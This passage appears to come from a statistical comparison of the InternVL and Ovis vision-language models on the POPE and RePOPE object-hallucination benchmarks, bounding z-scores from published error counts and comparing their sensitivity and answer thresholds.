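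The published totals don't show which questions each model got wrong, but they do limit how many only one model got right. InternVL missed 98 present objects and Ovis missed 210, so only one model was right on at most 308 positive questions, and z is at least 112 / √308, or 6.4. For absent objects, the difference is smallest in the random set, where InternVL had 60 false positives and Ovis had 22, so z is at least 38 / √82, or 4.2. Even if all three questions of one kind about a photograph always had the same result, these values would be 3.7 and 2.4, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

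Overall accuracy is less clear. The same calculation gives a z of at least 3.7 in favor of InternVL on the random set and at least 4.1 in favor of Ovis on the adversarial set. Both results could be weaker if errors cluster strongly by photograph. On the popular set, Ovis made 43 fewer mistakes, but z could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.6, so the comparison can't be settled without the models' individual answers.

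The models differ partly in how readily they answer "yes". On the random set, Ovis and InternVL both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.3 and differ mainly in their thresholds. On the adversarial set, Ovis also has the higher sensitivity, 2.4 against 2.2. On these figures, Ovis is the better choice for keeping invented objects to a minimum, though someone who would rather check a few false alarms than miss an object might choose InternVL. With RePOPE's corrected labels, Ovis leads in average F1 by almost three points.
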